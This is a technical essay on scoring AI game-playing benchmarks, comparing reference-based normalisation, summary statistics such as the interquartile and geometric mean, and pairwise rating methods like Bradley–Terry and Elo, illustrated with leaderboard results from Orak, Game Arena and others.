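An agent gets 0 if it matches the low reference and 1 if it matches the high one. The rescaled score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. If the references are random play and a human player, 0.5 means the agent's raw score is halfway between theirs. Many benchmarks multiply the rescaled score by 100.

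The units of the game cancel out. If H.E.R.O. counted in thousands of points, its reference scores would shrink by the same factor as the agents' scores. But the references now determine how much each game counts. The gap between the average normalised scores of agents A and B is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{x_{Aj}-x_{Bj}}{H_j-L_j},$$

so the weight of each game is one over the width of its reference range. The low reference affects the gap only through that width.

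*Orak* sets the low reference to zero and the high one to each game's maximum, so gaining 200 points in 2048 counts as much as raising the StarCraft II win rate by one percentage point. Few people would choose that weighting, but anyone can look it up, and adding another model doesn't change it.

### Random play and other simple agents

The crudest version sets the low reference to zero and the high reference to the absolute value of a random agent's average score, so a normalised score of 3 means three times what random play earns. Bellemare and colleagues tried this on Atari games and found two problems. In Freeway, the random agent scores close to zero, so the learning agents' 10 to 20 points become normalised scores in the thousands, while in Asteroids no learning agent gets above 1.

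The other problem is that the results depend on the score a game starts from. In Boxing, random play scores −1, BASS 16 and RAM 44, so the two learning agents get normalised scores of 16 and 44. If the game added 100 points to all three scores, the same play would give the two agents normalised scores of 1.17 and 1.45.

Random play is more useful as the low reference, with a stronger player at the top. Scores from *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which tests language models on six games, show why. In its version of 2048, random play averages 100.4. With extra software that describes the board in text and remembers earlier moves, o3 scores 128.0 and GPT-4o scores 106.7. GPT-4o's score is 83% of o3's, but its lead over random play is only 23% of o3's lead. Without the software, GPT-4o scores 70.4, which would be −1.1 on a scale with random play at 0 and o3's 128.0 at 1. Among models that can read images,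 40% of the runs without the software failed to beat random play.

Bellemare and colleagues also tried a wider reference set of 37 simple agents. One acts at random, 18 each repeat a single joystick action, and another 18 do so 95% of the time and otherwise act at random. The lowest score among the 37 is set to 0 and the highest to 1, so a score above 1 means that an agent has learned to do something these simple agents can't.

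This makes most games comparable, but not Zaxxon. The best simple agent scored 2 points there, while LSH, a learning agent that turns each screen into a short code, scored 3,365. If the worst simple agent scored 0, LSH's normalised score is about 1,700. Zaxxon then adds about 30 to LSH's average over 55 games, whereas an agent that matched the best simple agent in every game would average 1. Bellemare and colleagues note that LSH looks "dramatically superior" entirely because of this game. In their game-by-game comparison, LSH was significantly better than BASS in 17 games and significantly worse in 36.

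### Human players

Later Atari research settled on random play as 0 and a human's score as 1. The unit then means something people care about, and the rescaled scores still don't depend on the pool, because the human's score stays the same whichever agents enter. The quality of the human data matters a great deal, though. Bellemare and colleagues published a beginner's average scores over five plays of selected games, and the last two columns below use these scores as the high reference.

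| Game | Random | Beginner | BASS | RAM | BASS, normalised | RAM, normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 288 | 620 | 860 | 943 | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 156 | 665 | 594 | 11.60 | 10.13 |
| Boxing | −1 | −2 | 16 | 44 | −17.00 | −45.00 |
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 6,087 | 6,459 | 3,281 | 1.07 | 0.48 |
| Zaxxon | 0 | 820 | 2,069 | 304 | 2.52 | 0.37 |

Zaxxon no longer distorts the comparison, since even LSH would get only 4.1 there. But the beginner beat random play by just 48 points in Seaquest, so both agents get more than 10 in that game. In Boxing the beginner did slightly worse than random play, which makes the denominator negative. As a result, RAM gets a much lower score than the other agent even though it plays Boxing much better.

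(Bellemare and colleagues didn't use the beginner in this way, and said that accurate human benchmarks were beyond the scope of their work. They also pointed out that people often play without trying to maximise the score, and that they bring knowledge a learning program doesn't have.)

More players make the human reference score steadier, but someone still has to decide which human an agent should match. *Learn2Play Bench*, a set of 20 text games with hidden rules, recruited 21 to 30 students per game. Players repeat each game several times, and one measure uses the best score each player or agent reached. On this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 averages 80.1 with standard software. The best student in each game averages 84.3, and the average across all students is 43.6. The model therefore reaches 95% of the human level if that level is set by the best student in each game, and 184% if it is set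 by the average of all students.

Other benchmarks use a typical player as the reference. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 games from Steam and Apple's App Store, and set the median human score in each to 100. Each of the 106 participants played 10 of the games for two minutes, so each median comes from about 11 people. *ARC-AGI-3* counts actions and takes the upper-median first-time player as its reference.

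With so few players, the reference is a noisy estimate, and running the agents more often doesn't reduce that noise. If the humans happened to do badly in one game, that game counts too much for every agent in the table.

### The maximum score

Using the highest possible score as the reference avoids having to choose which human to compare against. A normalised score is then the share of the maximum that an agent achieved, so it can't exceed 1. The maximum can be hard to find. Some games have no upper limit, so designers pick a target instead, as Park and colleagues did with 20,000 points in the game 2048.

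A game has less influence on a plain average when its target score is far above what the models reach. In *Orak*, the best of the 15 models scores only 25.3 in the game 2048, so that game can separate two models by at most a quarter as much as StarCraft II can.

*Learn2Play Bench* labels the maximum score it uses as a reference for each game with the evidence behind it. Fourteen of the 20 maxima are exact, confirmed by a proof or a solver. Two are partial because a proof shows the score is reachable, but not that it is the best possible. The other four are estimates from a search or a cap on the score.

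Only four of the 20 games have estimated maxima, but they carry a third of the total weight. After pilot tests, *Learn2Play Bench* designated five games as especially hard and gave each a weight of 3, compared with 1 for each of the other 15, so the hard games make up half of the total. Three of the four games with estimated maxima are hard games. If somebody scored 25% above the estimated maximum in one of the four, every agent's normalised score in that game would have to fall by a fifth, and agents whose lead depends on that game could drop in the ranking.

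Rescaling with reference scores also doesn't make a game's scoring more fine-grained. In Roommates, a game about assigning people to rooms, the maximum is 7 points, so one extra point adds 14 on the normalised scale.

### The best and worst agents in the pool

A designer who has neither human data nor a known maximum can rescale scores using the agents' own results, setting the worst score in each game to 0 and the best to 1. Bellemare and colleagues call this inter-algorithm normalisation. It keeps every score between 0 and 1, so no game can produce a score of 1,700. But a 1 means only that an agent did better than the others, not that it played well. BASS gets 1.0 in the Atari game Venture, where none of the agents came near a human's score. With only two agents, the better one always gets 1 and the other 0, however large or small the gap between their original scores.

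*Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) still applies this method to each model's average score over 10 random seeds, and sets all scores to 0 if the models tie. It then multiplies the result by a separate score for observing the game to get an overall score. The model with the lowest average score in a game therefore gets an overall score of 0 for that game, no matter how well it observes the game or how narrowly it trails the other models.

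This choice makes the result depend on the pool of models again. With *Orak*'s scores rescaled this way, GPT-4o averages 0.713 and o3-mini 0.710. If we remove Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest model in the table, o3-mini leads by 0.704 to 0.696. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.0 in Street Fighter III and the next-worst models scored 13.3, so removing it shrinks the range in that game from 33.3 points to 20.0 and makes o3-mini's lead over GPT-4o there count for more. The same happens in Baba Is You, where o3-mini's lead is much larger. The removal barely changes the average ranks. In one game o3-mini gains half a place, but it stays behind GPT-4o overall.

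A strong newcomer has the opposite effect. If a new model scored 100 in the game 2048, the gaps between all the existing models would shrink to a quarter of their size. Designers can prevent this by freezing the best and worst scores at some date and letting later agents exceed 1. These frozen scores give a fixed reference, though not a particularly meaningful one.

### From normalised scores to one number

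Normalised scores still have to be combined across games. The mean includes every margin, even absurdly large ones like LSH's in Zaxxon, so Bellemare and colleagues compared it with the median. LSH no longer looked superior when they used the median. The median human-normalised score became a common way to report Atari results.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) criticised both summaries because a few games can dominate the mean, while the median ignores how badly an agent does in its weaker games. An agent could score zero in nearly half of the games and keep the same median. They proposed the interquartile mean, which pools the runs of all the games, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. With 25 games and four runs of each, it drops the 25 lowest and the 25 highest of the 100 run scores and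 averages the other 50. This removes outliers on the scale of Zaxxon, and the result varies less than the median because it rests on 50 runs instead of one or two in the middle. They also recommended reporting an interval around such a figure, calculated by resampling the runs. The order of the Atari agents they examined changed with the choice of summary.

Ying and colleagues use the geometric mean because their scores are very skewed. To avoid zeros, they clip every score to between 1 and 10,000, where 100 is the human median. The best of the seven models they tested reached 8.5. But the floor of 1 has a large effect on such figures, because the models scored less than that in 30% to 40% of the games. Suppose a model is at the floor in 35 of 100 games and scores 20 in the other 65. Its geometric mean is 7.0. With a floor of 0.1 it would be 3.1, while the arithmetic mean would hardly move,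 from 13.4 to 13.0. In effect, the choice of floor decides how severely to punish a complete failure. (Ying and colleagues' results also put the models in a different order by median than by geometric mean, although the differences among the top six aren't significant.)

Another option is to cap each normalised score at 1, so that an agent can't make up for failures in some games with superhuman results in others. Agarwal and colleagues use this to define an "optimality gap", the average amount by which an agent falls short of 1. But the cap hides all differences between scores above 1.

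*ARC-AGI-3* has already reached that point on its public games. It scores each level by squaring the ratio of the human's action count to the agent's, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. Credit for a level can reach 115%, and later levels count for more, but a game's total can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 100% for a finished game.

In March 2026, leading AI systems scored below 1% on the benchmark. In October, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, reported a score of 100.00 on the 25 public games for Claude Opus 5.0, using software that stores every image of the game and lets the model look back at them. It needed 7,302 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human reference. Another system, Tycho, also scores 100.00 with each of two models. The benchmark can no longer separate these three entries, and an agent that needed half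 as many actions would get the same score. (The software matters enormously here. Under the benchmark's official set-up, Han and colleagues report, Opus 5.0 scores 40.68.)

Finally, one can count the share of games in which an agent reaches a threshold score. The choice of threshold can decide the winner. In *Orak*, Gemini-2.5-pro scores at least 50 in nine games and GPT-5 in seven, but GPT-5 scores at least 80 in four games and Gemini-2.5-pro in three. Bellemare and colleagues avoid the choice by plotting the share for every threshold, which they call a score distribution. If one agent's curve is above another's everywhere, its mean, median and interquartile mean are all higher. If the curves cross, as they do for these two models, which agent comes out ahead can depend on which summary one uses.

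### Five games are too few to trim

Medians and interquartile means were designed for collections of dozens of games. With five games, the median is simply the score in one of them. Take five of the games in *Orak*:

| Model | Ace Attorney | Her Story | Stardew Valley | StarCraft II | Baba Is You | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 55.7 | 67.5 | 59.2 | 100.0 | 73.3 | 71.1 | 67.5 |
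| GPT-5 | 59.1 | 74.9 | 92.3 | 25.0 | 100.0 | 70.3 | 74.9 |

Both medians are scores from Her Story, so comparing them only shows which model did better in that game. GPT-5's median would be the same if its StarCraft II score were zero instead of 25.0.

Trimming has a different problem, which is that it can average different games for each model. If we drop each model's best and worst game and average the other three, GPT-5 leads by 75.4 to 66.7. But GPT-5's average covers Ace Attorney, Her Story and Stardew Valley, while Gemini-2.5-pro's covers Her Story, Stardew Valley and Baba Is You. Both averages leave out StarCraft II, where GPT-5 did very badly and Gemini-2.5-pro had a perfect record. With 50 games, trimming would still drop different games for each model, but about 25 would remain for each, and the dropped games would be a less peculiar selection.

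Pooling the individual runs, as Agarwal and colleagues do, doesn't help much. Ten runs of each of five games give 50 scores, and the interquartile mean discards about 12 at each end. If an agent finds one game far harder than the others, all 10 of its runs on that game are among the lowest 12, so none of them count towards the mean.

In a collection of 55 games, nobody can look into every odd score, so a summary that is robust to outliers is a sensible precaution. With only five games, designers can check whether an extreme score comes from a tiny denominator in the rescaling and, if so, replace the reference. If the references are sound, the extreme score is a fifth of the evidence, and there is little reason to throw it away.

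### The same table under different references

The average ranks below are midranks. The mean and median columns use Park and colleagues' scale, on which each game's maximum is 100. The pool column puts the worst of the 15 models at 0 and the best at 1. The last two columns divide each score by the average score of the three human novices. The first of these has no cap, and the second is capped at 1.

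| Model | Average rank | Mean | Median | Pool range | Relative to novices | Relative to novices, capped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 3.54 | 59.7 | 63.4 | 0.783 | 0.955 | 0.780 |
| GPT-5 | 3.54 | 57.8 | 66.1 | 0.751 | 0.842 | 0.805 |
| GPT-4o | 3.75 | 53.9 | 51.6 | 0.713 | 0.936 | 0.712 |
| o3-mini | 4.04 | 48.7 | 45.0 | 0.710 | 0.808 | 0.734 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.88 | 48.3 | 45.9 | 0.633 | 0.772 | 0.729 |
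| Claude-3.7 | 5.21 | 49.4 | 51.8 | 0.633 | 0.750 | 0.703 |

Claude-3.7 is sixth by average rank and fourth by mean score. DeepSeek-R1 outscores it in eight of the 12 games and ties with it in one, so ranks favour DeepSeek-R1. Most of those leads are small, and they total 50.5 points. Claude-3.7 leads in the other three games by a total of 63.0 points (33.3 in Minecraft, 26.7 in Baba Is You and 3.0 in Super Mario), which gives it the higher mean. It also overtakes o3-mini on mean score, mostly because of Pokémon Red, where Claude-3.7 scored 63.9 and o3-mini never left the house.

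These margins are informative but noisy. Claude-3.7 leads in Baba Is You because it cleared the level once in three attempts. The models in fourth to sixth place are within 1.1 points of one another, and one more win in StarCraft II, where each model played four matches, would add 2.1 points to a model's mean.

Dividing by the novices' scores changes the order again. GPT-4o now leads GPT-5 by 0.94 to 0.84, although it trails by almost four points on the original scale. The reversal comes from StarCraft II, where the novices averaged 33.3 with a spread of 57.7, which is what one win in three matches would produce. GPT-4o won all its matches there and gets a ratio of 3.0, while GPT-5 gets 0.75. Without StarCraft II, GPT-5 leads by 0.85 to 0.75.

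The novices could easily have won a different number of matches. Here is how that would have changed the three leading models' averages, with everything else as published:

| Novices' wins out of three | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (as published) | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o are level if the novices win two games, and GPT-5 leads if they win three. If the novices win none, the ratio can't be computed because it would divide by zero. The models' play is the same in every row, so the order of the top three depends on how a few beginners fared against a computer opponent.

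Capping each ratio at the novice level removes this distortion, because a ratio of 3.0 then counts as 1. GPT-4o drops from second place to fifth. It matches or beats the novices in five games, but its margins above them no longer offset its shortfalls in Baba Is You, 2048 and Super Mario. GPT-5 takes first place because it matches or beats the novices in six games, compared with three for Gemini-2.5-pro. Gemini-2.5-pro narrowly misses the novice level in two others, scoring 83.3 against 86.1 in Pokémon Red and 51.9 against 52.9 in Slay the Spire.

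### When the margins are worth keeping

The obvious objection to normalisation is that somebody has to choose the reference scores, and the choice can decide which agent wins. Average ranks also determine how much a gain in one game offsets a loss in another, but this depends on which agents are in the pool. Designers of a normalised benchmark at least set that trade-off themselves, and critics can dispute it.

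Normalised scores can also show how good the agents are, which ranks can't. *AtariBench* (2026) compares models that read images on 20 Atari games, mainly by average rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 have the best average ranks, and a random agent is consistently near the bottom. However, when *AtariBench* adds programs that were each trained for one specific game, they come first in 14 of the 16 games that have such a program. The models' average ranks in the original pool don't show how far they are behind these programs. A scale with the specialised programs at 1 would show this, and also whether next year's models have caught up.

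Fixed references make such comparisons over time possible. On *AI GameStore*, the best model in February 2026 reached 8.5% of the human median across 100 games. By October, GPT-5.6 Sol, using Han and colleagues' software, had passed the human median on the 10 games they tested. The two results cover different sets of games, so they don't measure the improvement exactly, but both compare models with the same kind of human player.

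The value of keeping the margins therefore depends mainly on how good the references are. If designers know the maximum exactly, or have scores from dozens of people, I expect a mean of normalised scores to be more informative than an average rank. Three novices are too few, and taking references from the pool loses the main advantage that normalised scores have over ranks. Ranks may still be better for a game like Darkest Dungeon, whose score mixes several units, even if its maximum is known.

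Reweighting the games shows how much the ranking in a particular table depends on its references. In *Orak*, Gemini-2.5-pro's scores add up to 716.0 and GPT-5's to 693.6, a difference of 22.4 points. Gemini-2.5-pro outscored GPT-5 by 75 points in StarCraft II. If that game counted 30% less than the others, the two models would tie, and any further reduction would put GPT-5 ahead. Llama-3.2-1B doesn't outscore GPT-5 in any game, so no choice of weights could put it ahead of GPT-5.

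## Comparing agents in pairs

Ranking and rescaling both start from one score per agent in each game. In chess or poker, that score depends on the opponents, so winning 60% of matches against strong models may be a better result than winning 80% against weak ones. Pairwise methods instead convert each individual result into wins, losses and draws between two agents, then estimate the agent strengths that best fit all of them together.

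### Turning any result into wins and losses

In a match between two agents, a win earns 1 point, a loss 0 and a draw usually ½. The score does not reflect the margin of victory. For example, a poker match in Game Arena lasts 100 hands, and the winner gets one point whether it finishes a few chips ahead or thousands.

A match with more players gives a record for every pair of them. In DECE, the arena of 10 Eurogames, three agents play each match, and Zhang and colleagues score an agent by the share of its opponents that finish below it, with half credit for ties. If agent $i$ takes place $r_i$ among $n$ players, its pairwise placement score is

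$$u_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left[\mathbf{1}(r_i<r_j)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}(r_i=r_j)\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With three players, first place earns 1, second place ½ and third place 0. Two agents that share first place get ¾ each.

The three records from such a match are not independent, because one lucky draw of cards can help an agent against both opponents at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each record a weight of ½ and resample whole matches when they estimate uncertainty. Game Arena's scheduler, the program that decides which matches to play next, ignored this problem in two games for teams of two, where it counted every match as four records. That made it overconfident. In simulations of one of these games, Plomecka and colleagues found that the scheduler had the order wrong in 1.68% of the pairs it considered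 settled. Counting each match once reduced this to 0.26%. (The leaderboard itself counts each match once.)

Solo games such as Super Mario have no matches at all, but one can still compare two agents' runs. Take every run of agent A with every run of agent B in the same game, and count how often A's score is higher:

$$\hat P(A>B)=\frac{1}{R_A R_B}\sum_{r=1}^{R_A}\sum_{s=1}^{R_B}\left[\mathbf{1}(x_{Ar}>x_{Bs})+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}(x_{Ar}=x_{Bs})\right].$$

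Agarwal and colleagues, who proposed the interquartile mean for Atari results, also recommend this measure. They average it over the games and call it the probability of improvement. In *Orak*, Gemini-2.5-pro won all four of its StarCraft II matches and GPT-5 won one of four. Gemini-2.5-pro wins 12 of the 16 comparisons between their runs and ties four, so its probability of improvement is 87.5%. In Baba Is You, GPT-5 cleared the level in all three runs and Gemini-2.5-pro in two, so GPT-5's probability of improvement is 67%.

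Comparing individual runs instead of averages removes much of the false precision in ranks. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 32.0 in Super Mario and GPT-5 averaged 31.6, so comparing averages gives Llama-3.3-70B a full win. If both models' runs vary as much as GPT-5's did and roughly follow a bell curve, Llama-3.3-70B would get further in only about 51% of comparisons between runs.

The measure has two weaknesses. First, it does not reflect the size of a failure. An agent that scores 51 in nine runs and 0 in the tenth has a 90% probability of improvement over one that always scores 50, although its average is only 45.9. Second, the comparisons share runs, so the 16 comparisons in the StarCraft II example are based on only eight runs.

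### The Bradley–Terry model

The simplest way to combine the records is to average each agent's points over all its rivals. That ignores how good the rivals were. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual correction in 1952. Their model gives each agent a positive strength $\gamma_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}.$$

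An agent with twice its opponent's strength wins two matches out of three. Only the ratios matter, so doubling all the strengths changes nothing.

To fit the model, one chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If agent $i$ took $s_{ij}$ points from its matches against $j$, the logarithm of that probability (leaving out a constant) is

$$\ell(\gamma)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}s_{ij}\,\log\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}.$$

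Let $W_i$ be agent $i$'s total points and $N_{ij}$ the number of matches between $i$ and $j$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives one condition per agent:

$$W_i=\sum_{j\neq i}N_{ij}\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}.$$

At the best fit, each agent's actual points equal the points that the model expects from its schedule.

A small example shows how to solve these conditions. Agents A, B and C play 15 matches per pair. A beats B 10–5, B beats C 10–5, and A beats C 12–3, so they have 22, 15 and 8 points. Start with all strengths at 1 and repeatedly replace each one by

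$$\gamma_i \leftarrow W_i\Big/\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{N_{ij}}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}.$$

In the first round, A's new strength is 22 divided by $15/2+15/2$, or 1.47. B's is 15/15 = 1 and C's is 8/15 = 0.53. Here are the first few rounds, with all the strengths rescaled so that C's is 1:

| Round | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 1.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.04 | 1 |
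| 3 | 3.76 | 2.03 | 1 |
| Limit | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1 |

The strengths 4, 2 and 1 fit perfectly, predicting that A beats B and B beats C two times in three, and that A beats C four times in five. If A and C had never met, the other 30 matches would have given the same strengths and the same 80% prediction for A against C. Predicting results for pairs that haven't met is useful in a large pool, but it relies on the model being right.

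Leaderboards usually report the strengths on the Elo scale, named after the chess statistician Arpad Elo:

$$R_i=400\log_{10}\gamma_i,\qquad P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}.$$

In the example, C has a rating of 0, B 120 and A 241. Leads of 50, 100, 200 and 400 points correspond to win probabilities of 57%, 64%, 76% and 91%. The zero point is arbitrary. DECE centres its ratings at 1500, while Game Arena's tables for single games put the weakest model at 0, so ratings from different leaderboards cannot be compared.

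An agent that loses every match has no finite rating, because lowering its estimated strength always improves the fit. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty on extreme strengths. In Century, a trading game, Qwen3.7-Plus finished behind both opponents in all 12 of its matches, and the penalty keeps its rating at 591. That number depends on the size of the penalty, and readers can infer little from it except that the model lost every match.

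Adjusting for opponents can matter even in a carefully balanced tournament. DeepSeek V4 Pro (with the OpenCode software) and GLM-5.2 both scored exactly 50% in Century, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's fitted rating is 62 points higher because it faced stronger opponents.

When all pairs have the same number of records, however, the adjustment never changes the order. A stronger agent then always has more expected points, so sorting by strength is the same as sorting by total points. In *Orak*, all 15 models played all 12 games, so comparing their average scores in each game gives 12 records per pair. A Bradley–Terry fit to these records puts the models in the same order as their average ranks, with Gemini-2.5-pro and GPT-5 still tied. Adding or removing a competitor also changes both orders in the same way. For a complete score table, the fit therefore adds estimated margins but no new evidence about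 the order.

### Draws

The basic model has only wins and losses, so Game Arena and DECE both count a draw as half a win for each side. This is simple and keeps the rule that actual points equal expected points. But it treats 40 draws the same as 20 wins and 20 losses, although 40 draws are much stronger evidence that two agents are equal.

Davidson's model adds a parameter $\nu$ for how common draws are. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two strengths, then

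$$P(\text{win})=\frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu},\qquad P(\text{draw})=\frac{\nu}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu}.$$

With $\nu=0$ this is the Bradley–Terry model. With $\nu=0.35$, two equal agents draw 15% of their matches, and two agents 200 points apart draw 13%.

No single value of $\nu$ fits every game. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol drew 26 of their 40 matches in Coin Game, where teams of two collect coins without communicating, and won seven each. Matching those results would require a $\nu$ of about 3.7. The same two models never drew in 200 poker matches. Plomecka and colleagues use Davidson's model only to simulate tournaments, where they also give the first player a bonus of 60 points. Their live ratings include neither a draw parameter nor a first-move bonus. The researchers account for the first-move advantage by having pairs play the same starting position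 twice with the seats swapped.

### Fitting all the matches at once

Chess players know Elo ratings as numbers that change after every game. If A had a predicted score of $p$ and actually scored $s$, its rating becomes

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A+K(s-p),$$

and B's falls by the same amount that A's rises. The constant $K$ sets the size of the steps, and 32 is a common choice.

These updates depend on the order of the matches. Suppose two agents start with equal ratings, A wins the first ten matches and B wins the next ten. With $K=32$, B ends up about 130 points ahead. If B had won its ten matches first, A would be 130 points ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit to all 20 matches at once gives the agents the same rating in both cases.

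Elo updates give extra weight to recent games, which makes sense for humans because they improve and get rusty, but a fixed version of a language model does neither. For this reason, *GAMEBENCH* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024), an early test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on nine obscure board and card games, used Bradley–Terry instead. Game Arena likewise refits all its matches periodically. When the software around a model changes, Game Arena enters the result as a new agent. Changing the software can matter as much as changing the model. New software raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 45.6 to 146.9.

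### Keeping one game from dominating

Every match counts equally in the likelihood, so fitting all the matches together lets the game with the most matches dominate the ranking. The number of matches usually depends on how much each one costs to run and how noisy the results are, not on how important the game is. Poker, for example, needs many matches because luck decides so many of them.

The direct matches between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show how much this can matter. The table gives Opus 5's share of the points in each game. The last column gives the share expected from the two models' ratings in that game alone, which are based on their matches against all opponents.

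| Game | Matches | Opus 5's share | Expected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkers | 4 | 100% | 84% |
| Lines of Action | 18 | 81% | 85% |
| Four in a Row | 10 | 80% | 87% |
| Dots and Boxes | 36 | 78% | 69% |
| Dark Hex | 40 | 63% | 50% |
| Coin Game | 40 | 50% | 49% |
| Poker | 200 | 41% | 44% |
| Bargaining | 22 | 36% | 41% |
| Chess | 8 | 0% | 7% |

If we pool all 378 matches, Opus 5 has 189.5 points and Sol has 188.5, which gives Opus 5 a lead of one Elo point. More than half of the matches are poker. If each game counts equally, Opus 5's average share of the points is 58.7%, a lead of about 61 Elo points.

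Game Arena gets this effect by giving every record in game $g$ a weight of $w_g=1/N_g$, where $N_g$ is the number of records in that game. Both $W_i$ and $N_{ij}$ become sums of weights, and the fit proceeds as before. Playing ten times as much poker would then make the poker evidence more precise without increasing its total weight. Two years earlier, Costarelli and colleagues had used the same weights to sample matches. They drew 10,000 random samples, with each match's chance of selection proportional to $1/N_g$, and averaged the ratings fitted to the samples.

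Even when all games have equal weight, one bad game can greatly lower an agent's overall rating. In *GAMEBENCH*, plain GPT-4 had an overall strength of −0.89 on a logarithmic scale, below the −0.50 of an agent that chose its moves at random. Costarelli and colleagues attributed this to GPT-4's defeats in one game, Sea Battle, and considered the penalty too harsh. Their tables show that GPT-4 also scored zero in another game, Air, Land, Sea. Using the Bradley–Terry model doesn't settle whether such failures should count fully. The same question arises when choosing between the mean and the median of rescaled scores.

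### Game Arena

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Kaggle run the largest current leaderboard of this kind. The edition of November 2026 covers 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and 147,015 matches. (Google owns Kaggle and also makes the two leading models.)

In five of the ten games, both players see everything: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, in which players try to join all their pieces into one group. In poker, Dark Hex and bargaining, some information is hidden from each player. The other two, Coin Game and Word Association, are team games with copies of one model on each team. Word Association resembles the party game Codenames.

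A full tournament among 39 models would have 741 pairings in each game, most of them between models of clearly different strength. To save money, the scheduler plans fewer matches for pairs whose order is already clear. Each pair starts with a target, usually 20 matches in each seat order, but 40 in Four in a Row and bargaining and 100 in poker. The scheduler then fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each game's results and estimates the confidence in each pair's order. The target stays the same up to 95% confidence and then shrinks, to 78% of its original size at 98% confidence and 49% at 99%. If later results lower the confidence, the target rises again.

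As a result, pairs within 40 points of each other play 96% of their maximum number of matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart play 16%. Compared with playing every scheduled pair to its maximum, this cuts the number of matches by 62% and the cost from $3.81 million to $1.44 million. Poker accounts for almost three quarters of what remains.

Plomecka and colleagues checked the method on an older chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 possible matches. They replayed it 200 times with the scheduler choosing which results to use. The scheduler needed 1,462 matches on average and always found the same top five as the full tournament. When the same number of matches was spread evenly over the pairs, the top five agreed in only 54.5% of the replays. However, the scheduler put the full tournament's runner-up first in 77.5% of the replays. The top two models were only 6.7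 points apart in the full tournament, and that gap was so uncertain that the runner-up may well have been the better model.

The top eight of the November leaderboard are below. The last two columns give their places in two of the games.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Games played | Place in chess | Place in Dots and Boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 | 416.2–431.6 | 9 | 1 | 39 |
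| Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 | 354.3–368.1 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356.1 | 348.6–363.5 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313.3 | 306.1–320.8 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 283.6 | 276.5–290.1 | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278.4 | 271.6–285.2 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 266.1 | 259.3–272.8 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 248.2 | 242.2–254.1 | 9 | 26 | 7 |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 63 points, so it should score 59% against Argon in an average game. It should score 88% against GPT-6 Luna, which is last with 77.8. Plomecka and colleagues obtained the intervals by resampling the matches within each pairing 500 times and refitting the statistical model each time. Of the 741 pairs of models, 691 are clearly separated, but only 11 of the 38 pairs adjacent in the ranking are.

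None of the top three models has played poker, because the poker data end on 8 October. GPT-6 Astra, in fourth place, has the highest poker rating. To see whether such gaps matter, Plomecka and colleagues refitted the leaderboard with only the 26 models that had played all ten games, and no model moved by more than two places. This is reassuring about those 26, but the refit excluded the top three.

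### One strength for ten games

The narrow intervals show how precisely the matches determine each rating, assuming that a single strength per model is the right description. That assumption is far off for Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranks first in six games and second in two more, but last of all 39 models in Dots and Boxes, even though it uses more tokens per turn there than any other model. The overall ratings predict that it scores 60% against Claude Fable 5.2, while the ratings for Dots and Boxes predict less than 1% in that game.

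Opus 5 and Sol, which were almost level in the earlier edition with 23 models, are a similar case. In November their overall ratings were 248.2 and 221.8, which predicts a score of 54% for Opus 5 in every game. Their ratings in the individual games predict scores for Opus 5 from 7% in chess to 87% in Four in a Row. These scores average close to 54%, but Opus 5's predicted score is near 54% in hardly any single game.

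Across all models and opponents, the average gap between two ratings is 235 points within a single game, which corresponds to a score of 79% for the stronger side. On the overall scale it is only 92 points, or 63%. The gap shrinks partly because some models are good at different games, as with Opus 5 and Sol. But it would shrink even if every game ranked the models in the same order, because games differ in how reliably the better player wins. Ratings span 1,648 points in chess but only 317 in bargaining. A single overall rating per model therefore understates the favourite's expected score in chess and overstates it in bargaining.

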